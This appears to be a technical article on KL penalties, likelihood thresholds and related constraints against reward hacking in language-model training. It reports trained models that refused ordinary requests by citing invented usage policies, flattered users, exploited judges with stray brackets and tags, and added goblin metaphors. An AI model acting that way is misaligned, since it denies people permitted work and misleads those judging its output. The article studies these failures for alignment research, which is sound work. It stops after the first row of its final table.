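# Ways of keeping a trained model close to its base model, and how well each restrains reward exploitation

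## Reward exploitation and the base model as a yardstick

Reward exploitation, also called reward hacking or overoptimization, occurs when an AI model raises its score on an imperfect measure of quality in ways that make its real quality worse. Language models are prone to it because of the last stages of their training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company usually takes a model that has learned to predict text, fine-tunes it on example answers, and then applies reinforcement learning. In that last stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and the others less likely. If the signals wrongly favour some behaviour, the update reinforces that too. The usual remedy is to keep the trained model close to the model it started from, but "close" can be defined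 in several ways, which restrain different behaviour.

In one well-documented case, OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 onward put goblins, gremlins and similar creatures into their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a single reward signal, which was meant to encourage the style of ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward tended to score answers with creature words above answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, nearly eighty times as many per response as elsewhere. As creature words became more common in training samples with the Nerdy prompt, they rose by almost the same proportion in samples without it, and many examples of the habit also ended up in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI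 retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward signal, but GPT-5.5 had already started training.

Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI concedes that one goblin in an answer could be harmless, even charming. The problem was how often the word appeared, which no check of individual answers would have caught.

### A model as a distribution over outputs

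A language model reads a prompt and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Repeating the step gives a probability for every whole output, since the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it. For three tokens:

p(y₁ y₂ y₃) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂)

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) treats a pretrained model as a policy, meaning a distribution over outputs or actions, and changes that policy by reinforcement learning. The base model is the policy before the change. Developers often reserve the name for the raw text predictor, but the reference point in reward training is usually a later model. According to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it is most often the instruction-tuned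 model and sometimes a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning, so it may already have some unwanted habits.

A toy model completes "The fault is" with three tokens. It picks "a" (probability 0.9) or "one" (0.1), then "small" (0.9) or "little" (0.1), then "error" (0.9) or "goblin" (0.1). For simplicity, no choice affects the next. The output "a small error" then has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, "a small goblin" has 0.081, and "one little goblin" has 0.001.

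Surprisal is minus the logarithm of such a probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the three outputs have surprisals of 0.32, 2.51 and 6.91 nats. An output's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, because the token probabilities multiply. Each common token here adds about 0.11 nats and each rare one 2.30. A long output therefore has a high surprisal even when nothing in it is unusual.

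Entropy is the average surprisal of the outputs that a model samples. For the toy model, it is 0.98 nats. The most likely output has a surprisal of 0.32 nats, well below that average, so a model's most likely output is not necessarily typical of it.

### Proxy reward and true reward

The true reward is what the designers want. The proxy reward is the score that training optimizes in its place, such as a reward model fitted to human preferences, a count of thumbs-up clicks, or a grade from another language model with a rubric. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) count a score as a proxy, rather than just a bad score, only if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Elsewhere, the two may diverge without limit. In their traffic control example, average vehicle speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as the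 driving roughly resembles normal human driving.

They call it reward hacking when optimizing such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. The goblins probably do not meet that definition, since a verbal tic hardly made the model worse overall than its base. They are exploitation in a looser sense, because the habit earned reward and nobody wanted it.

Researchers can rarely see the two rewards diverge, because they cannot observe the true one. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) addressed this by building a known flaw into the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on scores from a larger model acting as judge, and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as an answer that praises itself. The first judge's score alone stood in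 for the true reward. In six of eight runs, the combined score kept climbing while the first judge's score flattened or fell. The self-praising model trained on medical questions scored 36.1 on the HealthBench benchmark, compared with 47.4 for a model trained without the bonus and 42.8 for the model before any of this training, so it also meets the strict definition of hacking.

The base model's probabilities help determine which flaws the model learns to exploit first. Features that tended to accompany good answers early in training took over sooner, in one case by step 68, whereas self-praise took 478 steps on an instruction-following dataset. In the two runs without hacking, Wang and colleagues suspect that the rewarded feature was too rare in that kind of task for the model to discover. This is plausible, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model produces.

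Recent frontier models still cheat at tasks, according to developers' own documentation cited in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026). However, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less.

### Why closeness might help

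The argument for keeping a trained model close to its base model is that developers have reason to expect small errors from the proxy reward only on outputs similar to the base model's. This is because they usually fit a reward model to human comparisons between the base model's outputs, or design a score with that sort of output in mind.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes how the policy's outputs become less like those the reward model learned from as training continues. The reward model's scores keep rising while human judges find the answers no better, or worse. If the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, more labels on the starting model's outputs do not fix this, because even with unlimited data the best fit on those outputs is generally not the best fit on the new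 policy's outputs.

"Small errors" means errors that are small on average, weighted by how often the base model produces each output. Suppose the proxy overrates some output by 100 points and the base model produces it once in ten thousand samples. That output adds 0.01 to the average error, too little for any validation test to detect. If training makes the model always produce that output, the average error rises to 100.

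Ziegler and colleagues tried to deal with this by collecting fresh human labels throughout training, which helped with summarization but made little difference on simpler style tasks. Ackermann and colleagues instead reweight the old labels to match the new policy. Fresh labels are expensive, and reweighted estimates tend to be noisier. A closeness constraint needs no new labels and no knowledge of where the errors are, but it doesn't correct them. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the standard penalty "a last-resort hedge" because the policy still maximizes the same faulty score, only over a smaller region.

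### Readable text, a trustworthy signal, no harm

Developers keep a trained model close to its base model for three purposes, which discussions tend to conflate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, combines two of them in one sentence, saying that closeness keeps the policy near the outputs used to train the reward model and in the region where the language is of reasonable quality.

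Readable text is the most modest of the three. When Ziegler and colleagues rewarded positive sentiment and left out the penalty, the model produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" They treated the penalty as part of the task, with human labellers judging the style and closeness to the pretrained model keeping the text coherent. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) prints a more recent example of garbled text, a story by a reward-trained model in which a clump of stray symbols interrupts an otherwise normal opening sentence.

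A trustworthy reward signal requires more than well-written text. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, penalized distance from the starting model partly to keep the policy from drifting towards outputs unlike those the reward model had seen. The news summarizer of Ziegler and colleagues, trained under a penalty, wrote clean text but copied 98% of its sentences whole from the article. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time, possibly because copying is quick to check.

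This second function matters less when there is no learned reward model to become less accurate as the policy moves away from the base model. A rule that checks an answer works the same however far the policy has moved, although rules have loopholes too. Some large runs that train models to reason have dropped the penalty altogether, including one that used rule-based rewards.

The third job, keeping out harmful behaviour, relies much more heavily on closeness to the base model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) named their paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* after the idea that an agent held to a policy people trust should avoid what that policy would avoid. They doubt that this works when the base model merely predicts a trusted policy. Even without that doubt, text can easily be fluent and still harmful. During the 2019 experiments, a coding error flipped the sign of the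 reward while training still pulled the model towards natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to answer every prompt with fluent, sexually explicit text. Ziegler and colleagues were asleep during training and found this "maximally bad output" only when the run had finished.

A subtler failure reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o with changes that included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Offline evaluations had looked good, and users in a small trial had seemed to like it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. The third job had failed even though the first was done, since each reply was still ordinary, readable English.

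### Filters and limits on change

Two kinds of constraint keep a policy close to its base model. The first filters individual outputs, usually by their probability under the base model, to restrict what the policy can produce at all. The second applies to the whole output distribution and limits how much more often the new policy can produce outputs than the base model does.

The toy model shows how much these differ. A filter that admits anything up to 3 nats of surprisal admits "a small goblin", at 2.51. A policy that writes "a small goblin" every time satisfies that filter, although the phrase has gone from 8.1% of outputs to all of them. A rule that no output may become more than twice as frequent would cap it at 16.2%. But that rule lets "one little goblin" go from one in a thousand outputs to two in a thousand, whereas the filter forbids it outright, so the filter would be the better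 protection if that phrase were catastrophic.

Offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded behaviour, draws the same distinction under other names. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025) compare two kinds of constraint in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. A support constraint allows any action whose probability under the recorded policy exceeds a floor, while a density constraint bounds the divergence between the new policy and the recorded one. They find the density constraint too restrictive when the recorded behaviour is mostly poor, because the new policy has to stay near the bad actions even if the data also contain excellent ones. The support constraint leaves more room but needs an accurate model of the recorded behaviour. This is much less of a problem for language models, since the base model can compute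 the probability of any output exactly.

*Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the policy as unconstrained above the floor and free to pick the best action. That freedom is attractive if the rewards are right, but it also lets the policy exploit any errors in them.

A limit on change does not automatically stop goblins either. It would register a word that became 2.75 times as common, but if the word was rare to begin with, an average over all outputs would barely move. Much depends on how each constraint measures change:

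- A likelihood threshold is a filter that admits only outputs, or only tokens, whose base-model probability exceeds a floor.
- Typical-set sampling is a filter that admits only outputs whose surprisal is close to the entropy, so it excludes the unusually predictable as well as the bizarre.
- A KL penalty, the most common choice in 2026 according to Lambert, charges the policy for the average logarithm of the factor by which its outputs have become more likely.
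- A chi-squared penalty charges for the average factor itself, without the logarithm, so that a few enormous increases cost far more.
- A quantilizer samples from the best-scoring fraction of the base model's outputs, which puts a fixed ceiling on how much more often anything can happen.
- Best-of-N draws N outputs from the base model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.
- An occupancy-measure penalty compares how often the two policies visit each state and action over a whole episode, which matters when small changes in single choices lead somewhere the base policy rarely goes.

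## KL penalties

A KL penalty subtracts from the reward an amount proportional to the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence between the policy and the base model. For a policy π and a base model π₀, the divergence is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. The fraction is the probability ratio, the factor by which an output has become more likely. The divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the outputs the new policy produces. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

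In the toy model that completes "The fault is", a policy that always writes "a small goblin" raises that phrase's probability from 0.081 to 1. The ratio is 12.3 and its natural logarithm is 2.51, so the divergence is 2.51 nats. For any policy that always gives the same output, the divergence equals that output's surprisal under the base model.

Because the average is taken over the new policy's outputs, the penalty can be large when the policy gains a new behavior but is small when it loses an old one. A policy that never produces "goblin", and otherwise keeps the base model's proportions, has a divergence of only 0.11 nats. If it instead dropped half of the base model's outputs, by probability, the divergence would be 0.69 nats.

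### The tilted policy

Training with the penalty maximizes

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r is the proxy reward, E averages over the policy's outputs and β is the weight of the penalty. The best possible policy under this objective is the tilted policy, which multiplies each base probability by an exponential of the reward:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. The objective is the average of r(y) − β log [π(y)/π₀(y)]. Taking logarithms in the formula for π* shows that r(y) equals β log [π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this makes π₀ cancel and leaves

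J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π*.

Suppose a reward gives one point to any completion containing "goblin" and zero to all others. The base model writes "goblin" 10% of the time. The tilted policy does so 23% of the time at β = 1, 45% at β = 0.5 and 99.96% at β = 0.1. The effect of a given weight depends on the scale of the reward, so the weights in different papers are hard to compare.

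Outputs with equal rewards keep their base-model proportions. "A small goblin" stays 81 times as common as "one little goblin" at every β, so the policy isn't pushed towards odd phrasing that earns no extra reward. The same holds when a checker accepts some wrong answers along with the right ones. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) points out that the penalty then pulls the policy back to the base model's mix of accepted answers, which helps only if that mix is better than the one training would reach. In one of its experiments, training without a penalty made hacks rarer. A penalty of weight 0.3 cancelled that improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

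The formula also gives the penalty strength needed to contain a large error. Suppose again that the proxy overrates one output by 100 points, that the base model produces this output once in ten thousand samples, and that everything else scores about zero. The bad output makes up more than half of the tilted policy's samples once β falls below about 10.9. But at β = 10.9, a real improvement of one point raises an output's odds by less than 10%. A penalty strong enough to contain the error therefore also prevents most of the useful learning.

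### Reward as evidence

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains that without a KL penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the single output with the highest reward, or on several if they tie. The paper calls this distribution collapse and cites signs of it in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation, where models lost fluency and variety. Better exploration or a perfect reward wouldn't prevent it, and a language model that can write only one output is undesirable even if that output is the best.

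The formula for the tilted policy has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the tilted policy as the posterior. Maximizing J is the same as minimizing the divergence from π*, so KL-penalized reinforcement learning is a way of approximating the posterior.

Korbak and colleagues value the Bayesian view mainly because it separates choosing a target distribution from sampling from it. If a dialogue system must never curse, for example, the target is the base model's distribution with all cursing outputs removed and the probabilities of the others scaled up. Developers could train a model towards that target, or they could sample from the base model and discard any output that curses. Korbak and colleagues admit that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on choosing β. It also doesn't explain why reward grows roughly with the square root of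 the KL divergence during training, as other researchers had found.

The Bayesian reading explains well why a penalized model keeps writing readable and varied text. It is less reassuring about exploitation, because errors in the reward carry over into the updated model. If the reward overrates flattery, for example, the correct posterior is a model that flatters. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a very weak penalty amounts to treating the reward as absolute truth, whereas a strong penalty makes the update modest.

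### A total over tokens

Token probabilities multiply, so the logarithm of an output's probability ratio is a sum with one term per token. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual setup, in which the policy receives a penalty at each token and the reward model's score once, at the end. The objective depends on the total penalty, however unevenly the tokens contribute to it.

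A one-off switch of behaviour therefore adds little to the KL divergence. Suppose a base model opens one answer in a hundred with a refusal. A policy that always opens with a refusal, and then continues as the base model would have, adds log 100, or 4.6 nats, in the first few tokens and nothing after that. Over an answer of 1,000 tokens, this averages less than 0.005 nats per token. A slight change of style that adds 0.05 nats on every token comes to 50 nats over the same answer, about eleven times as much as the switch to refusing everything. Cohen and colleagues use the low KL divergence of such switches as part of their case against relying on a base model that merely predicts a trusted policy.

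Refusing requests is a realistic example of reward exploitation. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes training Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on scores from a judge model that reasons before grading. The policy learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented usage policy that forbade them, and add a note praising the refusal as correct. When a user asked for 350 words on habits worth changing, it replied that writing text was against the rules. The policy scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, where GPT-4.1 is the judge, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

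That run had no KL penalty, and it isn't clear that one would have prevented the behavior. The opening refusal would add little to the penalty, because instruction-tuned models already refuse some requests, but the invented policies that follow are probably much less likely under the base model.

### True reward against distance

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic study of how true reward changes with KL divergence. Human labels were too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so the study used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and treated its score as the true or "gold" reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which Gao and colleagues used to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using either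 best-of-N or reinforcement learning, the latter mostly without a KL penalty.

In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for fitted constants that differ between the two methods, the curves were:

- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (a − b log d)
- Best-of-N: R(d) = d (a − b d)

According to the first formula, a policy loses everything it gained in gold score by the time its KL divergence reaches 7.4 times the value at which that score peaks. For best-of-N, the factor is 4. Gao and colleagues concede that the first formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They chose the second formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to N = 60,000.

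Larger proxies mainly delayed the decline. In the reinforcement learning runs, the same value of *a* fitted every proxy size, while *b* shrank steadily as the proxies grew. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

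Gao and colleagues attribute part of the lost reward to noise in the proxy. Selecting for a high score also selects for errors that happen to raise the score, so the true gain is smaller than the proxy gain. But in the simplest models, this alone can't make the true reward fall. They suspect the fall comes mostly from the policy drifting away from the outputs the proxy was trained on.

In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. The penalty only made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve, which the paper compares to early stopping. It did raise the proxy score at a given distance, and so widened the gap between the proxy and the gold reward. The paper warns that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization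 (PPO), also restrains each update relative to a recent version of the policy. That restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and the paper does not explain why.

If the penalty works like early stopping, it is still useful, but developers have to know where to stop, and they can't determine that from KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement. A policy can also move far from the base model in ways unrelated to reward, or change its behaviour substantially through a small, targeted shift.

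### What later measurements added

The rise and fall also appears without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula to the win rates of these policies. A quadratic in d fits about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact shape of the curve.

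Liu and colleagues tested the KL penalty again with newer models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B against a 14-billion-parameter judge that grades without reasoning first, and a much larger model supplied the gold scores. They tried no penalty and penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and every run showed similar reward hacking.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy should move, given the amount of preference data behind the reward. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL budget, and p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. No policy can then gain more than

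σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

One term in the minimum comes from the KL budget, since moving a distribution by K nats can raise the average of a normally distributed reward by at most σ√(2K). The other comes from the data. M comparisons give information about at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the best of n normal draws lies only about σ√(2 log n) above the average. Past a budget of roughly log(pM), the data can't support any further improvement. The sensible budget therefore grows very slowly with the number of comparisons, and a hundred times as many justify only about 4.6 more nats.

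Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to provide the gold scores and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gold score grew about as predicted, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99, though for the smallest proxy, growth with log M fitted about as well as growth with its square root. They selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model and did not train a policy by reinforcement learning. The advice to scale the budget with the logarithm of the data is plausible, but nobody has tested it on reinforcement learning, which it is meant for.

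### Heavy-tailed errors

All these measurements concern particular reward models. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether a small KL divergence can guarantee anything about true utility in general. It writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. The answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare among the base model's outputs. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, as with a power law, and a light tail otherwise.

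The main theorem in "Catastrophic Goodhart" is that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the base model, a policy can have an average proxy reward as high as you like while its KL divergence from the base model is as close to zero as you like.

One can construct such a policy by taking all the outputs that score above some high level t and scaling up their probabilities evenly until they total c/t, for a constant c. Since each of these outputs scores above t, this raises the average reward by about c or more. The KL divergence is at most about c/t times the surprisal of scoring above t. With a heavy tail, that surprisal grows more slowly than t, so raising t brings the KL divergence toward zero while the gain in average reward stays at about c or more, however large c is.

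For example, let the probability of a reward above t be 1/t³ and let c be 1. At t = 1,000, the policy raises the probability of these outputs from one in a billion to one in a thousand. This increases expected reward by at least about one point, with a KL divergence of 0.013 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the same gain requires only 0.00003 nats. If the probability were e^(−t) instead, a light tail, the same gain would require about one nat in both cases. The KL divergence is so small in the heavy-tailed case because it depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio. A chi-squared penalty would be about 1,000 for the change at t = 1,000.

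A policy built this way almost always behaves like the base model but occasionally produces an output whose proxy reward is far too high. If the true utility has a light tail, the policy's average utility ends up no higher than the base model's, however large the proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The term may mislead a little, since the theorem shows only that none of the improvement is real, which doesn't mean the outputs do harm.

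Light tails give better results. If the reward has a light tail, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the average reward. If error and utility are also independent and both light-tailed, and utility is unbounded, expected utility grows without limit as β goes to zero, so a weaker penalty is better. Kwa and colleagues find much the same divide between heavy and light tails when they simply condition on a high proxy score, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to KL divergence.

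To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model with Starling. The scores looked roughly normal, which means light tails, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also ran an automated search for strings that Starling overrates. The best one scored only about 2.6 points above the chat model's average and had a surprisal of about 1,340 nats. Using it in 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.026.

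Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible strings. They also note that their theorem proves bad policies exist, but whether training finds them depends on the training dynamics. The independence assumption behind their positive result also seems to fail in practice. Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the outputs with the largest errors probably also tend to be bad.

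A bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case, but some true rewards, such as trading profits, are heavy-tailed. Clipping them would leave a trading agent with no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming an enormous one. The bound is also a weak guarantee. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the tilted policy can make an output at most exp(1/β) times as likely as the base model does, which is about 22,000 times at β = 0.1.

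### Estimating the penalty

The KL divergence between a policy and its base model can't be computed exactly, because the sum runs over too many possible outputs. Training programs estimate it from samples, and many do so slightly incorrectly. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compares two estimators that both give the right divergence on average. The first is the log of the probability ratio at each sampled token, or −log s, where s is the token's probability under the base model divided by its probability under the policy. The second adds s − 1 to make the estimate less noisy, giving s − 1 − log s.

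A correct estimate of the KL divergence can still produce the wrong gradient. Programmers can subtract the estimate from the reward, so that training favours outputs with a low penalty, or they can add it to the loss and differentiate it directly. Direct differentiation omits the effect of policy changes on which outputs are sampled. For the plain log ratio, the resulting gradient averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without keeping the policy close to the base model.

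Only one of the four combinations, the plain log ratio in the reward, gave an unbiased push towards the tilted policy. The less noisy estimator made training collapse when it was put in the reward. In the loss it was biased but stable, and GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the most widely used family of algorithms for training models to reason, uses this version. Models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems, did better with the unbiased version than with GRPO's. For the 7-billion-parameter model, at a penalty weight of 0.05, the relative improvement averaged 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on science questions outside the training domain.

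Liu and colleagues put the penalty in the loss, as GRPO does, so they tested all four weights on the biased version. Gao and colleagues got a similar result before GRPO existed, so a faulty estimator is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Which recipes still use it

By 2026, developers no longer agreed whether to include the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two families of open models, abandoned it for tasks with rule-based rewards. The penalty slows training, and dropping it lets the model move further from its starting point. The Kimi team kept it to make training more stable. Liu and colleagues left it out by default because they saw no benefit.

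*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes a further drawback of the penalty. The optimal policy under the penalty keeps some probability on every output the base model might produce, so once a policy is close to that optimum, making bad outputs still rarer lowers its overall score.

Where the penalty is still used, its weight is often small. *A Comedy of Estimators* used 0.005 for asynchronous training, in which the samples come from an out-of-date copy of the policy. Those runs were unstable without a penalty, and this weight stabilized them only with either of the two stable estimators. In the paper's ordinary runs, larger weights consistently gave worse results.

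Ackermann and colleagues compared training with and without the penalty on several kinds of reward. They also tested their own alternative, gradient regularization, which steers training towards regions where small changes to the model's parameters barely change its reward. They reason that sharp peaks in a proxy reward are often errors. The first row of the table shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to reference answers. The other rows show accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

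| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Rule-based check, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule-based check, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language model as judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model as judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

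The KL penalty was useless or harmful when a rule checked the answers, but it helped when a language model judged them. Without the penalty, models trained against the judge learned to exploit it with large numbers of brackets and made-up HTML tags, and the larger model lost almost all its arithmetic ability. This supports the teams that dropped the penalty for rule-based rewards, but it suggests that dropping it is risky with a learned reward or a judge.

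The results for the judge are compatible with the penalty working like early stopping, because a run without it may have gone on too long. The first row is harder to explain that way, because Ackermann and colleagues stopped all of those runs early, based on their win rate in training, and the penalty still added more than eight points. The comparison with gradient regularization is less certain, because they did not tune the penalty's weight for the mathematics problems and they put the penalty in the loss. Their theory also allows that gradient regularization could favour a proxy error if the error is broad and flat.

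### Moving the reference

Some developers keep the penalty but regularly replace the reference model with the current policy. These resets were originally meant to stop the penalty from overwhelming the reward late in a long run. After a reset, the policy's distance from the reference is zero again, so the policy can keep changing.

If each stage reaches its optimum, the first multiplies the base probabilities by exp(r/β), and the second multiplies the result by exp(r/β) again. After k stages the policy is proportional to π₀ exp(kr/β), which is the optimum of a single run with weight β/k. For example, ten stages at a weight of 0.1, with a reset after each, have the same optimal policy as one run at 0.01.

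Each stage's penalty measures only the distance from the model that stage started with, so it doesn't include the distance accumulated over earlier stages. In the toy model with one point for "goblin" and β = 1, four stages raise the word's share of outputs from 10% to 23%, 45%, 69% and 86%. The divergence within each stage is at most 0.12 nats, and the four sum to 0.38. The divergence between the final policy and the base model is 1.58 nats, about four times that sum.

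Gao and colleagues assumed something similar when they analysed repeated rounds of training, each with a new reward model. In their runs the square root of the KL divergence grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so they added up square roots across rounds. Four equal rounds then give sixteen times the divergence of one. On their fitted curve, dividing a fixed distance d into k rounds raises the final true reward by b d log k, because each new reward model learns from new labels on the current policy's outputs. A reset that keeps the old reward model doesn't provide this benefit.

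Ackermann and colleagues found that resets can help even when the reward model stays the same. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, a policy with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% with an ordinary penalty. No fixed penalty weight they tried matched the resets, although the theoretical optimum is the same. They believe that long stages let training settle in flatter regions, where they found the reward model to be more accurate. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model from another family, the two methods performed about equally, at 82.0% and 82.5%, and in the instruction-following experiment at 3 billion parameters, the ordinary penalty did better.

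Resetting the reference model also changes which behaviour the penalty preserves. Each new reference includes whatever the previous stage learned, so if a habit earned undeserved reward in one stage, the penalty discourages the model from losing it in the next. Similarly, a habit can carry over between generations of models. GPT-5.5 was fine-tuned on examples of the goblin habit, so a KL penalty measured from it would help preserve that habit.

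## Likelihood thresholds

A likelihood threshold excludes any output whose likelihood under the base model falls below a set floor, whatever reward it would earn. A KL penalty has no such cutoff, so a high enough proxy reward can make any output common, however unlikely the base model is to produce it.

With S(y) for the surprisal of an output y and n for its length in tokens, the main versions are:

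- A floor on the total admits y only if S(y) ≤ c, so the base model must give it a probability of at least e^(−c).
- A floor on the average admits y only if S(y)/n ≤ c. Researchers often report e^(S(y)/n), the perplexity, instead of the average itself.
- Token truncation works during generation. At each step, it sets the probability of the least likely next tokens to zero and scales up the rest so that they sum to one.

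Truncation rules differ in which tokens they keep. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most likely token's. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling because no single k suits every context. Hundreds of words could follow "She walked into the", but very few could follow "the President of the United", so a k large enough to keep most of the options in the first case allows nonsense in the second.

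In the toy model, a nucleus with p = 0.9 keeps only the likelier token at each step, so the output is always "a small error". With p = 0.91, it keeps every token. No per-token rule can admit "a small goblin" and exclude "one little goblin", because every rare token in the model has the same probability, 0.1, and the rule applies regardless of how many of them an output contains. A floor on the likelihood of the whole output can separate the two phrases, because each additional rare token lowers that likelihood.

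### Short outputs and loops

A floor on an output's total log-likelihood is a cap on its total surprisal. It favours short outputs, because each added token can only raise the surprisal, so no single cap suits both short and long outputs. Holtzman and colleagues measured an average perplexity of 12.38 for human-written web text under GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters), or about 2.5 nats per token. At that rate, a cap of 100 nats would exclude most ordinary text longer than 40 tokens. A cap of 500 nats would admit ordinary passages of 200 tokens, but also a 40-token answer in which every token had a probability of one in 270,000.

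Dividing by length removes this problem but creates another. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web pages, generating 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each of several decoding methods. These included greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, and beam search, which keeps several partial outputs and extends the most probable ones. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

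| Text | Perplexity | Nats per token | Repetitive passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 12.38 | 2.52 | 0.28% |
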